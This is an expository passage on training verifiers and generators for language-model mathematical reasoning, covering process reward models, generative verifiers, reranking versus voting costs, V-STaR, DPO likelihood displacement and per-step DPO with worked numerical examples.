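Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, argue that the method estimates the wrong quantity. It estimates the chance of finishing successfully from a step, which depends on the model completing the solution as well as on whether the step is correct. *SCAN* (2025) likewise attributes the errors mainly to the completing model's limits. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, try to correct the labels. They use a language model to detect completions that repaired the step, then lower the inflated estimates.

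### Verifiers that write out their judgment

A scoring verifier reads a solution and outputs a number, although checking a solution can take as much reasoning as writing one. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained language models to give the judgment as text. In the simplest version, the verifier reads a problem, a solution and a question asking whether the answer is correct. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning then raises the probability of "Yes" after right solutions y⁺ and "No" after wrong solutions y⁻:

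$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^{+})}\big[\log p(\text{Yes}\mid x,y^{+})\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y^{-})}\big[\log p(\text{No}\mid x,y^{-})\big]$$

The probability of "Yes" is the score. This version did no more than slightly better than a scoring verifier.

The larger gain came from having the verifier write a step-by-step check before its verdict. To make training examples, the researchers showed Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro a correct solution as it wrote each check, and kept the checks whose verdict matched the mark of the solution being checked. Showing it a correct solution was important because a check that merely guesses the verdict will still match the mark half the time. When reranking, the verifier writes 32 separate checks of each candidate and averages the resulting probabilities of "Yes", so a mistake in one check matters less.

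A 9-billion-parameter verifier of this kind raised Gemini 1.0 Pro's score on GSM8K from 73% to 93.4%. Although the verifier had trained only on grade-school problems, it also raised the score on the 500 MATH problems from 28% to 44.6% with 32 candidates. On college mathematics questions, accuracy was 47.6% with a single answer, 53.0% with a scoring verifier and 56.1% with the written checks.

In one example from *Generative Verifiers*, two streaming services cost $10 each, with 20% off for buying both. The candidate solution gives the price of the pair as $8 instead of $16. The scoring verifier rated it 0.999, while the written checks averaged 0.0015.

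### Right answers with faulty reasoning

When a solution reaches the right answer by bad reasoning, an outcome label marks it as correct, so the verifier is trained to score that reasoning highly. A verifier trained this way can still sometimes detect bad reasoning. Cobbe and colleagues give an example from GSM8K in which their verifier, trained only on final-answer labels, correctly gave a low score to a solution with faulty steps and a right answer.

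Yes-or-no questions are harder because a guess is right half the time. On StrategyQA, a set of such questions that require several facts, Kawabata and Sugawara found that a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model got 59% of answers right, but only 19% of those right answers had valid reasoning. They used GPT-4, supplied with the relevant facts, to judge the reasoning, and its judgments agreed moderately well with their own labels.

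They then changed the verifier's positive examples. The generator compared eight of its own solutions with right answers in a knockout tournament, two at a time, and only the winner went into the training set. They tested the verifier on sets of five candidates: one with a right answer and valid reasoning, two with right answers and invalid reasoning, and two with wrong answers. On a set of science questions, the verifier picked the valid solution 53.1% of the time, up from 38.9% with ordinary training. On StrategyQA, the figure rose from 30.1% to 39.0%.

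The share of right final answers rose only slightly, from 52.4% to 54.8% on the science questions and from 67.1% to 67.3% on StrategyQA. Rationale-aware training mainly affects which of the solutions with right answers the user sees. This matters to anyone who reads the explanation, but accuracy doesn't measure it. Adding more comparisons also made the results worse, because the model comparing the solutions was biased towards longer explanations and a bigger tournament magnified this bias.

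Zhang, Zheng and colleagues found a sharper version of the same mismatch when they trained process models on three sources of step labels. The generator, a 7-billion-parameter model, wrote eight candidates per problem. The last column comes from ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step, and combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on sound ones:

| Source of step labels | Labelled solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) | Error-finding score |
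|---|---|---|---|
| Completions | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| A language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

Of the three verifiers, the one that was worst at finding errors was the best at reranking, but the reranking differences were small and all three did worse than majority voting, which scored 66.2%. A strict verifier loses some accuracy because it rejects solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Several public process reward models also gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions, so they were in effect judging the answer.

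The remedy was to keep only the roughly 40% of examples on which the completions and a language-model judge agreed about where the error was. A 7-billion-parameter verifier trained on the filtered data reached 67.6% in best-of-8 and 73.5 on error-finding. A 72-billion-parameter version reached 69.3% in best-of-8, only slightly above the 68.9% of an outcome model of the same size. These results therefore support step labels much more strongly for finding errors than for picking answers.

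Cleaner labels can still improve answers. In Lightman and colleagues' small-scale experiment, an outcome model trained on the same solutions did noticeably better when the large process model labeled them than when a final-answer check did. They selected from up to 500 candidates, while Kawabata and Sugawara used five. A verifier that has learned to accept bad reasoning probably has more chances to make a mistake with a larger pool.

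### What reranking buys for the same computation

Studies often compare verifiers with majority voting at an equal number of candidates, which ignores the cost of checking. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, count it. If one check takes λ times as many tokens as one solution, S solutions with V checks each cost

$$C(S,V) = S\,(1+\lambda V)$$

in units of one solution. With their fine-tuned verifier λ was 2, so a candidate with 32 written checks costs as much as 65 unchecked ones. Four checked candidates use the same budget as a vote among 260.

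At equal budgets, voting scored higher than the generative verifier until voting stopped improving, at around 128 solutions. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH problems, the verifier needed 8 times the computation to match voting, and 128 times to beat voting's best score by 3.8%. For QwQ-32B, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, verification on the 2025 AIME needed 4 times the computation to match voting, and 16 times for a 2.5% gain. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so that gain is less than one problem.

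Generative verification helped more on hard problems, where the most common answer is often wrong. On the 2024 AIME it nearly doubled the Llama model's score, but used 256 times the computation. For large compute budgets, Singhi and colleagues found that the best number of solutions grows as C^0.57 and the best number of checks per solution as C^0.39, where C is the budget. With ten times the budget, the best allocation should have about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many checks of each.

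Scoring verifiers are far cheaper. Montgomery and colleagues used one with 1.5 billion parameters to rerank 32 candidates from a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Scoring all 32 took 2% of the computation spent on generating them, while a single written check of each by a 32-billion-parameter generative verifier took over 50% more than generating them. The scores did not help much on their own, but they did when combined with voting (all figures are percentages, and GPQA is a set of science questions):

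| Selection method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample, no selection | 67.0 | 51.9 | 62.1 | 56.9 |
| Majority vote | 83.4 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
| Highest score (best-of-32) | 79.1 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
| Score-weighted vote | 85.6 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 65.0 |
| Mean score, with a penalty for rare answers | 85.5 | 69.1 | 67.8 | 65.6 |

A score-weighted vote adds up the scores of all solutions that share an answer. Suppose attempts 2 and 6 at the milk problem both answer 700, and a verifier gives them 0.9 and 0.5. It gives the three correct solutions, which answer 616, scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7. Best-of-8 returns 700 because attempt 2 has the highest score, but the weighted vote returns 616 because its scores total 2.3, compared with 1.4 for 700.

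Montgomery and colleagues report that these combined methods beat generative verification by up to 15.3% on the 2025 AIME at equal running time. That figure overstates their advantage because it applies to a budget of only 13.8 minutes on one processor. By their own timings, the generative verifier can handle only one or two candidates in that time, while the faster verifier can handle 16. At 15.7 minutes, enough for the generative verifier to check four candidates, the lead was 2.8%. Beyond about 22 minutes, the generative verifier could do better than the combined methods.

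*Exploration-Driven Optimization for Test-Time Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) adds that the choice between best-of-n and voting depends on how well the verifier suits the task. On MATH problems, best-of-n beat voting when it used a strong process model and lost to voting when it used a weaker one. On a harder mix that included AIME problems, voting beat best-of-n with either model.

On this evidence, voting is the sensible default when answers are easy to compare, and a scoring verifier that takes little compute is worth adding. Written checks make sense for hard problems when the compute budget is large. Singhi and colleagues and Montgomery and colleagues used open models with at most 70 billion parameters, so the exact multiples may not hold for today's much stronger models.

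### Where selection stops helping

A verifier can select a right answer only if the generator wrote one. In Zhang, Zheng and colleagues' tests, at least one of eight candidates was right on 74.7% of problems. Voting got 66.2%, so perfect selection could have added 8.5 points. Their best verifier added 3.1. Reranking can still help when right answers are rare. Lightman and colleagues' process model regularly picked out correct solutions to problems that the generator solved only a few percent of the time. At a 3% success rate, 100 samples contain at least one right solution 95% of the time, but voting will usually miss it.

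Every new query also needs its own batch of candidates. In tests by Montgomery and colleagues on a single processor, generating one answer to an AIME problem took about four and a half minutes, and generating 32 took 24 minutes. The scoring verifier then took 1.7 seconds. With a verifier this fast, nearly all the time spent on reranking goes to generating solutions that the user never sees.

More candidates can also make the result worse, because a larger batch is more likely to include a wrong solution that the verifier scores above every right one. If one in 1,000 of a generator's solutions to a problem is wrong in this way, the chance that a batch contains one is 1% with 10 candidates, 33% with 400 and 96% with 3,200. With Cobbe and colleagues' 6-billion-parameter verifier, results improved up to 400 candidates and then declined. Results also got worse with more candidates for Wang, Li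 and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter verifiers, but kept improving for their 70-billion-parameter verifiers.

Taking a vote among several high-scoring solutions reduces the risk. Cobbe and colleagues got the best results by using the top 3 to 5 of 100 candidates, or about the top 30 of 3,200. But voting can also override a good verifier. With Wang, Li and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter generator, adding voting lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 92.4% on GSM8K, where the verifier was strong, and raised it from 44.5% to 45.2% on MATH problems.

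A verifier also goes out of date when the generator changes. With a 7-billion-parameter generator, Wang, Li and colleagues' process model scored 37.3% on MATH problems, compared with 35.1% for voting. After they improved that generator with reinforcement learning, the same verifier scored 41.1%, compared with 42.3% for voting. They suspect it was no longer good enough to judge the stronger model, whose remaining mistakes may well have been harder to spot. A developer who improves the generator will probably have to collect its new failures and train the verifier again.

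## Why one loss can give a good verifier and a worse generator

V-STaR, which Hosseini and colleagues published in 2024, collects new wrong answers for the verifier as the generator improves. They used Llama 2 and Code Llama models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, the current generator wrote 16 solutions to every training problem, and a program marked each solution right or wrong. The researchers added the right solutions to the generator's training set, then fine-tuned the original pretrained model on the whole set to get the next generator. They added all the solutions, right and wrong, to the verifier's training set.

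The V-STaR verifier is an ordinary language model with no separate part that outputs a score. Hosseini and colleagues trained it with DPO on pairs of a right and a wrong solution to the same problem, which makes right solutions more probable relative to wrong ones. The system ranks candidate solutions by their probability under this model and returns the most probable. The verifier can also write its own solutions, but the researchers found that it got worse at solving problems as training went on, even though its ranking improved.

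### What V-STaR gained

V-STaR beat earlier methods by 6 to 17 percentage points in mathematics and by 4 to 12 in code. These figures mix two kinds of comparison, because systems with a verifier got a best-of-64 score and generators without one got a pass@1 score. V-STaR's generator learns only from right answers, as the STaR-style baseline's does, so the whole gain over that baseline comes from drawing 64 samples and choosing among them. The comparison with an older verifier method is fairer because that method also chose among 64 samples.

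Hosseini and colleagues report both scores for one variant, in which the verifier also helped choose the generator's training data. On a set of short programming problems, the generator alone solved 46.3%, and best-of-64 solved 53.2%.

They also worked out how to estimate best-of-k without repeating the experiment many times. Sort N candidates by score, best first, and let c_j be 1 if the candidate in place j is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then

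$$\text{best-of-}k \;=\; \sum_{j=1}^{N-k+1} c_j\,\binom{N-j}{k-1}\Big/\binom{N}{k}$$

The first binomial counts the groups of k in which candidate j has the top score, and the second counts all groups of k. For the verifier that ranked attempt 2 first on the milk problem and the three correct solutions next, best-of-2 accuracy is (6 + 5 + 4)/28, or 0.54, as found earlier.

Collecting the data in three rounds of 16 solutions per problem worked better than a control that drew all 48 in a single round. On the programming problems, the later rounds improved the verifier more than they improved the generator.

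### The score inside the DPO loss

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the loss as a way to train a language model on human preferences without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the derivation. It starts from the generator that best trades off a reward r against a KL penalty of weight β, the same one that gave the odds formula for RLVR:

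$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a problem, so it disappears when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's. What remains, β log(π/π_ref), is the implicit reward. It is positive for answers that have become more probable than they were under the reference model, and negative for answers that have become less probable. DPO puts it into the pairwise loss that some scoring verifiers use, with y⁺ for the right solution and y⁻ for the wrong one:

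$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

For each pair, the loss depends only on the gap between the implicit rewards of the right and wrong solutions. The gap widens if the right solution becomes more probable, but also if both become less probable and the wrong one falls further. The loss has no term for any other answer.

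### Better at ranking, worse at solving

Hosseini and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter verifier with DPO on GSM8K, using three values of β. During training, they measured best-of-64 when it ranked solutions and pass@1 when it wrote them. Within about 2,000 updates, best-of-64 had risen significantly and pass@1 had fallen. They do not explain the decline, but a small example shows how the DPO loss allows it.

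Suppose that a generator gives probability 0.40 to the right answer, 0.59 to one wrong answer, and 0.01 to everything else, all of it wrong. The developer trains a copy with DPO on the pair, with β = 1. Two possible results are:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Everything else | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.693 |
| Result A | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.066 |
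| Result B | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.066 |

In both results the right answer is ten times as probable as the wrong one, so the loss is the same. But when the model answers by itself, it is right 90% of the time in result B and only 20% of the time in result A, which is half as often as before training.

Model A is still a good verifier for the old generator. Suppose its 0.78 is spread evenly over a thousand answers, so each has probability 0.00078. If the old generator writes four candidates, model A picks the right answer whenever it is among them, which happens 87% of the time. Before training, the model would have ranked the wrong answer first and picked the right one only when no candidate had the wrong one, about 3% of the time. Training therefore raised best-of-4 accuracy from 3% to 87% but cut pass@1 from 40% to 20%.

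A model's score as a verifier can rise while its score as a generator falls, because a verifier only judges text that another model has written. The old generator almost never writes any of the thousand stray answers, so the high combined probability model A now gives them hardly affects the ranking. But when model A writes its own answers, it produces one of these stray answers 78% of the time.

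If the 0.78 had gone to a single wrong answer, the ranking would suffer too, because model A would score that answer above the right one. The old generator writes that answer once in 100 samples, so it would rarely appear among four candidates. With 64 candidates, it would appear in 47% of batches, and the verifier would choose it each time.

### Where the lost probability goes

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use "likelihood displacement" for cases in which training reduces the loss but also lowers the average log-probability of the preferred answers. They call it benign if the probability shifts to equally good answers, such as paraphrases of the preferred ones, and catastrophic if it shifts to much worse answers.

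They produced it with a single prompt that asked the model whether it agreed with a statement, using one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" became more likely.

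They explain this by how a language model scores words. At each position, the model computes a list of numbers, called the hidden state, and compares it with a fixed-length list for each word in its vocabulary. The better the match, the more probable the word. DPO moves the hidden state along the difference between two words' lists, towards the preferred word and away from the rejected one. When the words are similar, subtracting one list from the other cancels most of what they have in common, including much of their meaning.

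In a made-up example, each word has a vector of two numbers, the first for negation and the second for emphasis: (1, 0) for "No", (1, 1) for "Never" and (−1, −1) for "Yes". Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (0, −1), which lowers emphasis and leaves negation unchanged. The dot product of this difference with each word's vector is 0 for "No", −1 for "Never" and +1 for "Yes". "No" gains on "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" gains on both.

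For longer answers, Razin, Malladi and colleagues derived a similarity score from the hidden states. If H⁺ and H⁻ are the sums of the hidden states along the preferred and rejected answers, the score is ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖², where the first term measures how well the two sums line up. They sorted a set of chat preference pairs by this score and trained models on groups of 512. Preferred answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the groups with the lowest scores.

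Right and wrong solutions to a mathematics problem often have a lot in common. Attempts 1 and 2 at the milk problem may be identical until they reach 200 gallons, after which one subtracts the 24 unsold gallons and the other moves on to the price without subtracting them. The identical beginning cancels out of the DPO loss, so the loss does nothing to keep those correct steps probable.

*Smaug* (Pal and colleagues, 2024) had already linked the problem to pairs that differ in only a few characters. In Razin, Malladi and colleagues' tests on chat data, that simpler measure did not predict which pairs caused the damage. *MaPPO* (2025) credits Pal and colleagues and a second group with showing, both mathematically and in experiments, that the DPO update often lowers the probability of the preferred answer.

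*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) gives another explanation, the squeezing effect. When training lowers the probability of an already improbable answer, the freed probability goes mainly to the most probable answer. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.70 to a common wrong answer, 0.28 to the right one, and 0.02 to a rare wrong answer that training penalises. One gradient step of size 1 on that penalty alone, applied directly to the logits, changes these to 0.79, 0.21 and 0.004. The right answer loses about a quarter of its probability. DPO also raises the right answer's probability, which counteracts this effect, but the effect grows stronger late in training, when the rejected answers have become very improbable.

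*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) reports this pattern with pairs of correct and incorrect programs. DPO lowered the probability of both programs and shifted it to the output the model had favoured before the update. Fine-tuning on the correct programs first did not prevent this.

Displacement can weaken the behavior that training was meant to strengthen. Razin, Malladi and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of the model's own responses. Its refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. In over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals, so the training mostly lowered the probability of one refusal relative to another.

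Displacement may often be harmless in ordinary chat, where many different responses are acceptable, but it is riskier in reasoning problems. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites four studies in which DPO tended to make models worse at mathematics and reasoning, and notes that only a few responses to such problems are correct. Probability that leaves a correct solution is therefore more likely to move to a wrong one.

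### How good a verifier DPO makes

A DPO model that solves problems badly might still be the best available verifier. In V-STaR, Hosseini and colleagues thought DPO was the better way to train a verifier. On GSM8K, a scoring verifier trained on the same data failed to make good use of more than four candidates. That may be due more to their particular scoring verifier than to any advantage of DPO, since the one Cobbe and colleagues trained in 2021 gave better results with more candidates, up to 400. Hosseini and colleagues also trained only LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights, so the result may not hold when all the weights are trained. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues later found that verifiers trained to answer "Yes" or "No" in text beat DPO verifiers.

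A model trained with the DPO loss can learn to recognize right answers without learning to write them. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) found this in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, which investigated why DPO-style verifiers tend to do worse on new data than verifiers with a separate scoring head, a small added layer that turns the hidden state into a number. They were testing one suggested reason, that a DPO model has a harder job because raising its score for a right answer also means learning to write that answer. They used Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start, which are easy to check but can be very hard to find. A 1-billion-parameter model trained with the DPO loss told valid routes from invalid ones in 99.3% of new pairs, compared with 98.0% for a model with a scoring head. When asked to produce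 routes, the DPO model did not write a single valid one, even for the networks in its training set.

They also proved that a model can learn to verify without learning to generate. A DPO-style model can score every right answer above every wrong one by a margin δ while the total probability of right answers grows by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). With δ/β = 3, that factor is about 20. If the reference model generates a right answer once in a billion tries, the trained model may still need about 50 million tries to generate one, even though it verifies answers perfectly.

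In this proof the generator improves slightly, whereas V-STaR's got worse. The difference comes from answers outside the training pairs. The implicit reward ranks answers by how many times more probable training made them. If it ranked every right answer above every wrong one, the total probability of the right answers would have to rise, because probabilities add up to one. So if a model's chance of solving a problem falls, its implicit reward must rank some wrong answer to that problem at least as high as a right one. In result A, each stray answer became 78 times as probable as before, so the implicit reward ranks the stray answers highest. V-STaR ranks by plain probability, which can still put the right answer first if there are many stray answers and each is rare.

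Razin, Lin and colleagues attribute the weakness of DPO-style verifiers to their dependence on exact wording. Their implicit reward is a sum over the specific tokens in an answer, and raising the probability of one phrasing can lower that of another with the same meaning. A scoring head uses the hidden state, which represents meaning more directly. In a test with eight handwritten responses that agreed or disagreed with a statement, both kinds of verifier ranked the original responses perfectly. On reworded versions, the scoring head was still always right, but the DPO-style verifier was right only 2% of the time.

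The gap is smaller on realistic data and depends on what changes between training and testing. These are averages over six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, as the percentage of pairs that each verifier ranked correctly:

| Training data | Test data | Scoring head | DPO-style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat examples | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat | Reworded or translated chat | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
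| Mathematics | New mathematics examples | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics in a different style | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The fifth row matters most for reranking solutions, since a verifier often has to judge a new generator whose wording differs from the old one's. In that row, the DPO-style model did barely better than chance. Its one clear win came when a verifier trained on chat had to judge mathematics and code, and Razin, Lin and colleagues do not establish why. A scoring head therefore seems safer for a verifier that will rank solutions in unfamiliar wording.

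### Keeping the right answers likely

The obvious remedy for displacement is to reward the model directly for keeping right answers probable. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, add the usual fine-tuning loss on the right solution to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} \;-\; \alpha\,\frac{\log\pi(y^+\mid x)}{|y^+|}$$

Here |y⁺| is the length of the solution in tokens, and α, which they set to 1, controls the strength of the new term. If each answer in the three-answer example is a single token, the total loss is now 1.68 for result A and 0.17 for result B, so minimizing it favors the model that solves the problem.

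They started from the chat version of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. For each GSM8K training problem, the model wrote 30 solutions, from which they made 10 pairs of a right and a wrong one, adding a human-written solution to the right ones. They trained on these pairs, had the new model write new solutions, and repeated the process. They did much the same with MATH problems and with ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The scores below are percentages for single answers, with no verifier or voting:

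| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| Fine-tuning on the right answers only | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| Plain DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| Plain DPO after that fine-tuning | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO with the added term, first round | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |
| DPO with the added term, last round | 81.6 | 86.7 | 20.8 |

The second and fifth rows come close to the fair test described earlier, because both models learned from the same right answers and only one also learned from the wrong ones. Training on the wrong answers added 7.9 points on GSM8K and 5.0 on ARC-Challenge. On MATH it added 0.9 points, or 45 problems out of 5,000, which could be chance. The last row is not a fair comparison with the second, because the researchers ran fine-tuning on right answers for only one round.

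Plain DPO did worse than fine-tuning on the right answers in two of the three tasks, and on MATH it did no better than the untrained model. Fine-tuning first and then applying DPO did even worse on those two tasks, so it matters that the new term acts throughout DPO training. On ARC-Challenge, though, plain DPO beat fine-tuning by 3 points, so wrong answers can help without the term.

The probabilities that Pang and colleagues tracked on GSM8K fit this account. Plain DPO made right solutions less probable. Fine-tuning on right answers alone made them more probable, but it raised the probability of wrong solutions almost as much, presumably because the two share so much text. DPO with the added term made right solutions more probable and wrong ones less probable.

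New samples also helped. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round gave 74.8% on GSM8K, while a second round with newly written solutions gave 78.0%. The gain then shrank to 3.1 points in the third round and 0.5 in the fourth. As it improved, the model also produced fewer wrong answers to train on. On ARC-Challenge, the number of usable pairs fell from about 20,000 in the first round to 5,000 in the third.

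Changing the data can work better than changing the loss. In Razin, Malladi and colleagues' refusal experiment, adding a fine-tuning term to the loss kept refusals from falling, but training with plain DPO on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar responses raised the refusal rate further. This may not hold for mathematics, where removing similar pairs could discard the ones that show most precisely where a solution went wrong.

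Other papers change the DPO part of the loss itself. *MaPPO* lowers the rejected answer's probability less strongly. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) proposes SquareDPO and tests it on 92,900 preferred summaries. Many of these became much less probable after one pass of ordinary DPO. SquareDPO limited this displacement, but that is not evidence of better reasoning.

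### Training on fresh samples

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied how often the model being trained wrote new solutions for the DPO pairs. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems and measured its single-answer accuracy on the 500 MATH problems. Accuracy rose from 47.4% to 53.7% with DPO on solutions collected once, before training. It reached 58.9% when the model wrote new solutions every 100 updates, 58.7% when it did so at every update, and 58.1% with GRPO. The last three results are too close to tell apart, given standard errors of over a point.

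Adding Pang and colleagues' term did not help in these runs with fresh samples. Lanchantin and colleagues attribute this to the right answers not losing much probability anyway. Pairing every right answer with every wrong one, instead of picking one pair at random, made no substantial difference. They did not compare these runs with training on right answers alone, so the results show the value of fresh samples more clearly than the value of the wrong answers.

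The three-answer example suggests why fresh samples would help. A developer who keeps using the original pairs will never see that model A has moved most of its probability to stray answers. If model A writes the next batch, 78% of it will be stray answers. The checker will mark them wrong, and they will become the rejected answers in the next pairs. Pang and colleagues' model also wrote new solutions between rounds, but each round trained it for up to 5,000 updates on a fixed set, which leaves much more time for probability to shift unnoticed.

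Displacement can still occur when the responses are sampled from the current model. It occurred in the refusal experiment, which used the model's own responses, though it collected them only once, before training. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) also reports a form of displacement in models trained with GRPO to answer questions using a search engine. In one of its worst cases, the right and wrong attempts were identical except that the wrong one cut a team's name short at the end.

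## Learning from the step where an answer goes wrong

A solution with a wrong final answer can still contain a lot of correct work, as attempt 2 at the milk problem showed. Training that lowers the probability of the whole text also makes those correct steps less likely. Researchers use the term credit assignment for working out which steps caused a success or failure.

*Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,000 wrong solutions from a training run. In 88% of them, at least one correct step came before the first error, and these correct openings made up 34% of the solution on average.

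In 2024, Setlur and colleagues made the main early case that failures can improve a generator directly if training assigns credit to single steps. They had GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new problems and solutions modelled on GSM8K and MATH, and fine-tuned two open models, DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama2-7B, on them. Each fine-tuned model then attempted the same problems many times, and its wrong attempts were the failures used for training.

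### The value of a step

The value of a step is the chance that the model reaches the right answer if it continues from there. A developer can estimate it by sampling completions from that point, as *Math-Shepherd* does to label steps for a verifier. The advantage of a step is the change in value that it brings:

$$A(y_i) = Q(y_1,\dots,y_i) - Q(y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

Here y_i is step i, and Q is the chance of success after the listed steps.

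Setlur and colleagues illustrate this with a shopping problem. Four apples and three pears cost $25, and seven apples and six pears cost $49. How much does one apple cost? If x is the price of an apple and y the price of a pear, the quick route is to double the first equation, which gives 8x + 6y = 50, and subtract the second, which leaves x = 1. Suppose instead that a model adds the two equations, gets stuck and guesses. The success rates below are invented:

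| Step | Chance of success afterwards | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Writes 4x + 3y = 25 and 7x + 6y = 49 | 0.60 | |
| Adds them to get 11x + 9y = 74 | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| Rearranges to y = (74 − 11x)/9 | 0.27 | −0.03 |
| Guesses y = 5 | 0.00 | −0.27 |
| Instead of guessing, doubles the first equation and subtracts the second | 0.90 | +0.63 |

The equation 11x + 9y = 74 is true, so a person labeling steps as correct or incorrect would accept it. But it has the lowest advantage in the table because it leads this model away from a method that works. A stronger model might recover easily, and the step's advantage would then be close to zero.

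The advantages along a solution add up to the final result minus the starting value. Here the sum is −0.30 − 0.03 − 0.27 = −0.60, because the model began with a 60% chance of success and ended with none. A model therefore can't raise this total by padding a solution with harmless steps, though it can under some later methods.

### Training on the step that ruins a solution

*Self-Explore* (2024) introduced the training method that Setlur and colleagues call per-step DPO. The method samples several completions from each step of a wrong solution. The first step from which no completion reaches the right answer is the "first pit". In the apple problem, this would be the guess that y = 5. The method then makes a DPO pair in which the prompt is the problem plus every step before the pit. The rejected answer is the pit alone, and the preferred answer is a completion from just before the pit that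 reached the right answer. Because the earlier steps are part of the prompt, the loss does not penalise them.

Setlur and colleagues used eight wrong solutions per problem and five completions per step. They counted a step as a pit only if all five completions failed, so they were in effect estimating the step's value for best-of-5, which makes recoverable mistakes look mild. With the invented rates, the chance that at least one of five completions succeeds is 0.99 after the two equations, 0.83 after adding them, 0.79 after rearranging, and 0 after the guess. Five completions is also a small sample, so all five would fail after the adding step 17% of the time, and the method would then mark that step as the pit.

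They also proved that a version of this training is equivalent to advantage-weighted reinforcement learning, which fine-tunes on each step with a weight of e^(A/β), where A is the step's advantage. The theorem assumes that both sides of a pair continue the same partial solution, and that the preferred continuation is chosen at random with a probability determined by the difference in their advantages. Under these assumptions, DPO produces a model in which the probability of each next step is its old probability times e^(A/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

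In the apple problem, suppose that after rearranging, the model guesses 70% of the time and takes the quick route the other 30%. With β = 0.3, the value Setlur and colleagues used for GSM8K, the weight on the quick route is multiplied by 8.2 and the weight on the guess by 0.41. The model would then take the quick route about 90% of the time, and its chance of success from that point would rise from 27% to 81%.

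The main experiments meet the theorem's conditions only roughly. The published algorithm pairs a complete correct solution with a wrong solution cut off just after its pit, so the two don't share an opening, and the rejected text still includes some good steps.

### What "eight times the data" means

Setlur and colleagues varied the number of synthetic problems from 8,000 to 128,000. Fine-tuning a model on its own correct answers worked as well as ordinary fine-tuning on twice as many problems. Adding the wrong answers through per-step DPO matched ordinary fine-tuning on eight times as many, on both GSM8K and MATH.

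These multiples measure data, not accuracy, and the accuracy gains are much smaller because errors fall slowly as data grows. With D problems, the error rate after ordinary fine-tuning was roughly proportional to D^(−0.15) on GSM8K and D^(−0.05) on MATH. Those exponents give the following reductions:

| Training | Equivalent amount of synthetic data | Fewer errors on GSM8K | Fewer errors on MATH |
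|---|---|---|---|
| Own right answers only | 2 times | 10% | 3% |
| Per-step DPO | 8 times | 27% | 10% |

A model that gets 60% of MATH problems wrong would therefore get about 54% wrong after the eightfold gain. The wrong answers account for only a factor of four in data when fairly compared with training on the model's own right answers.

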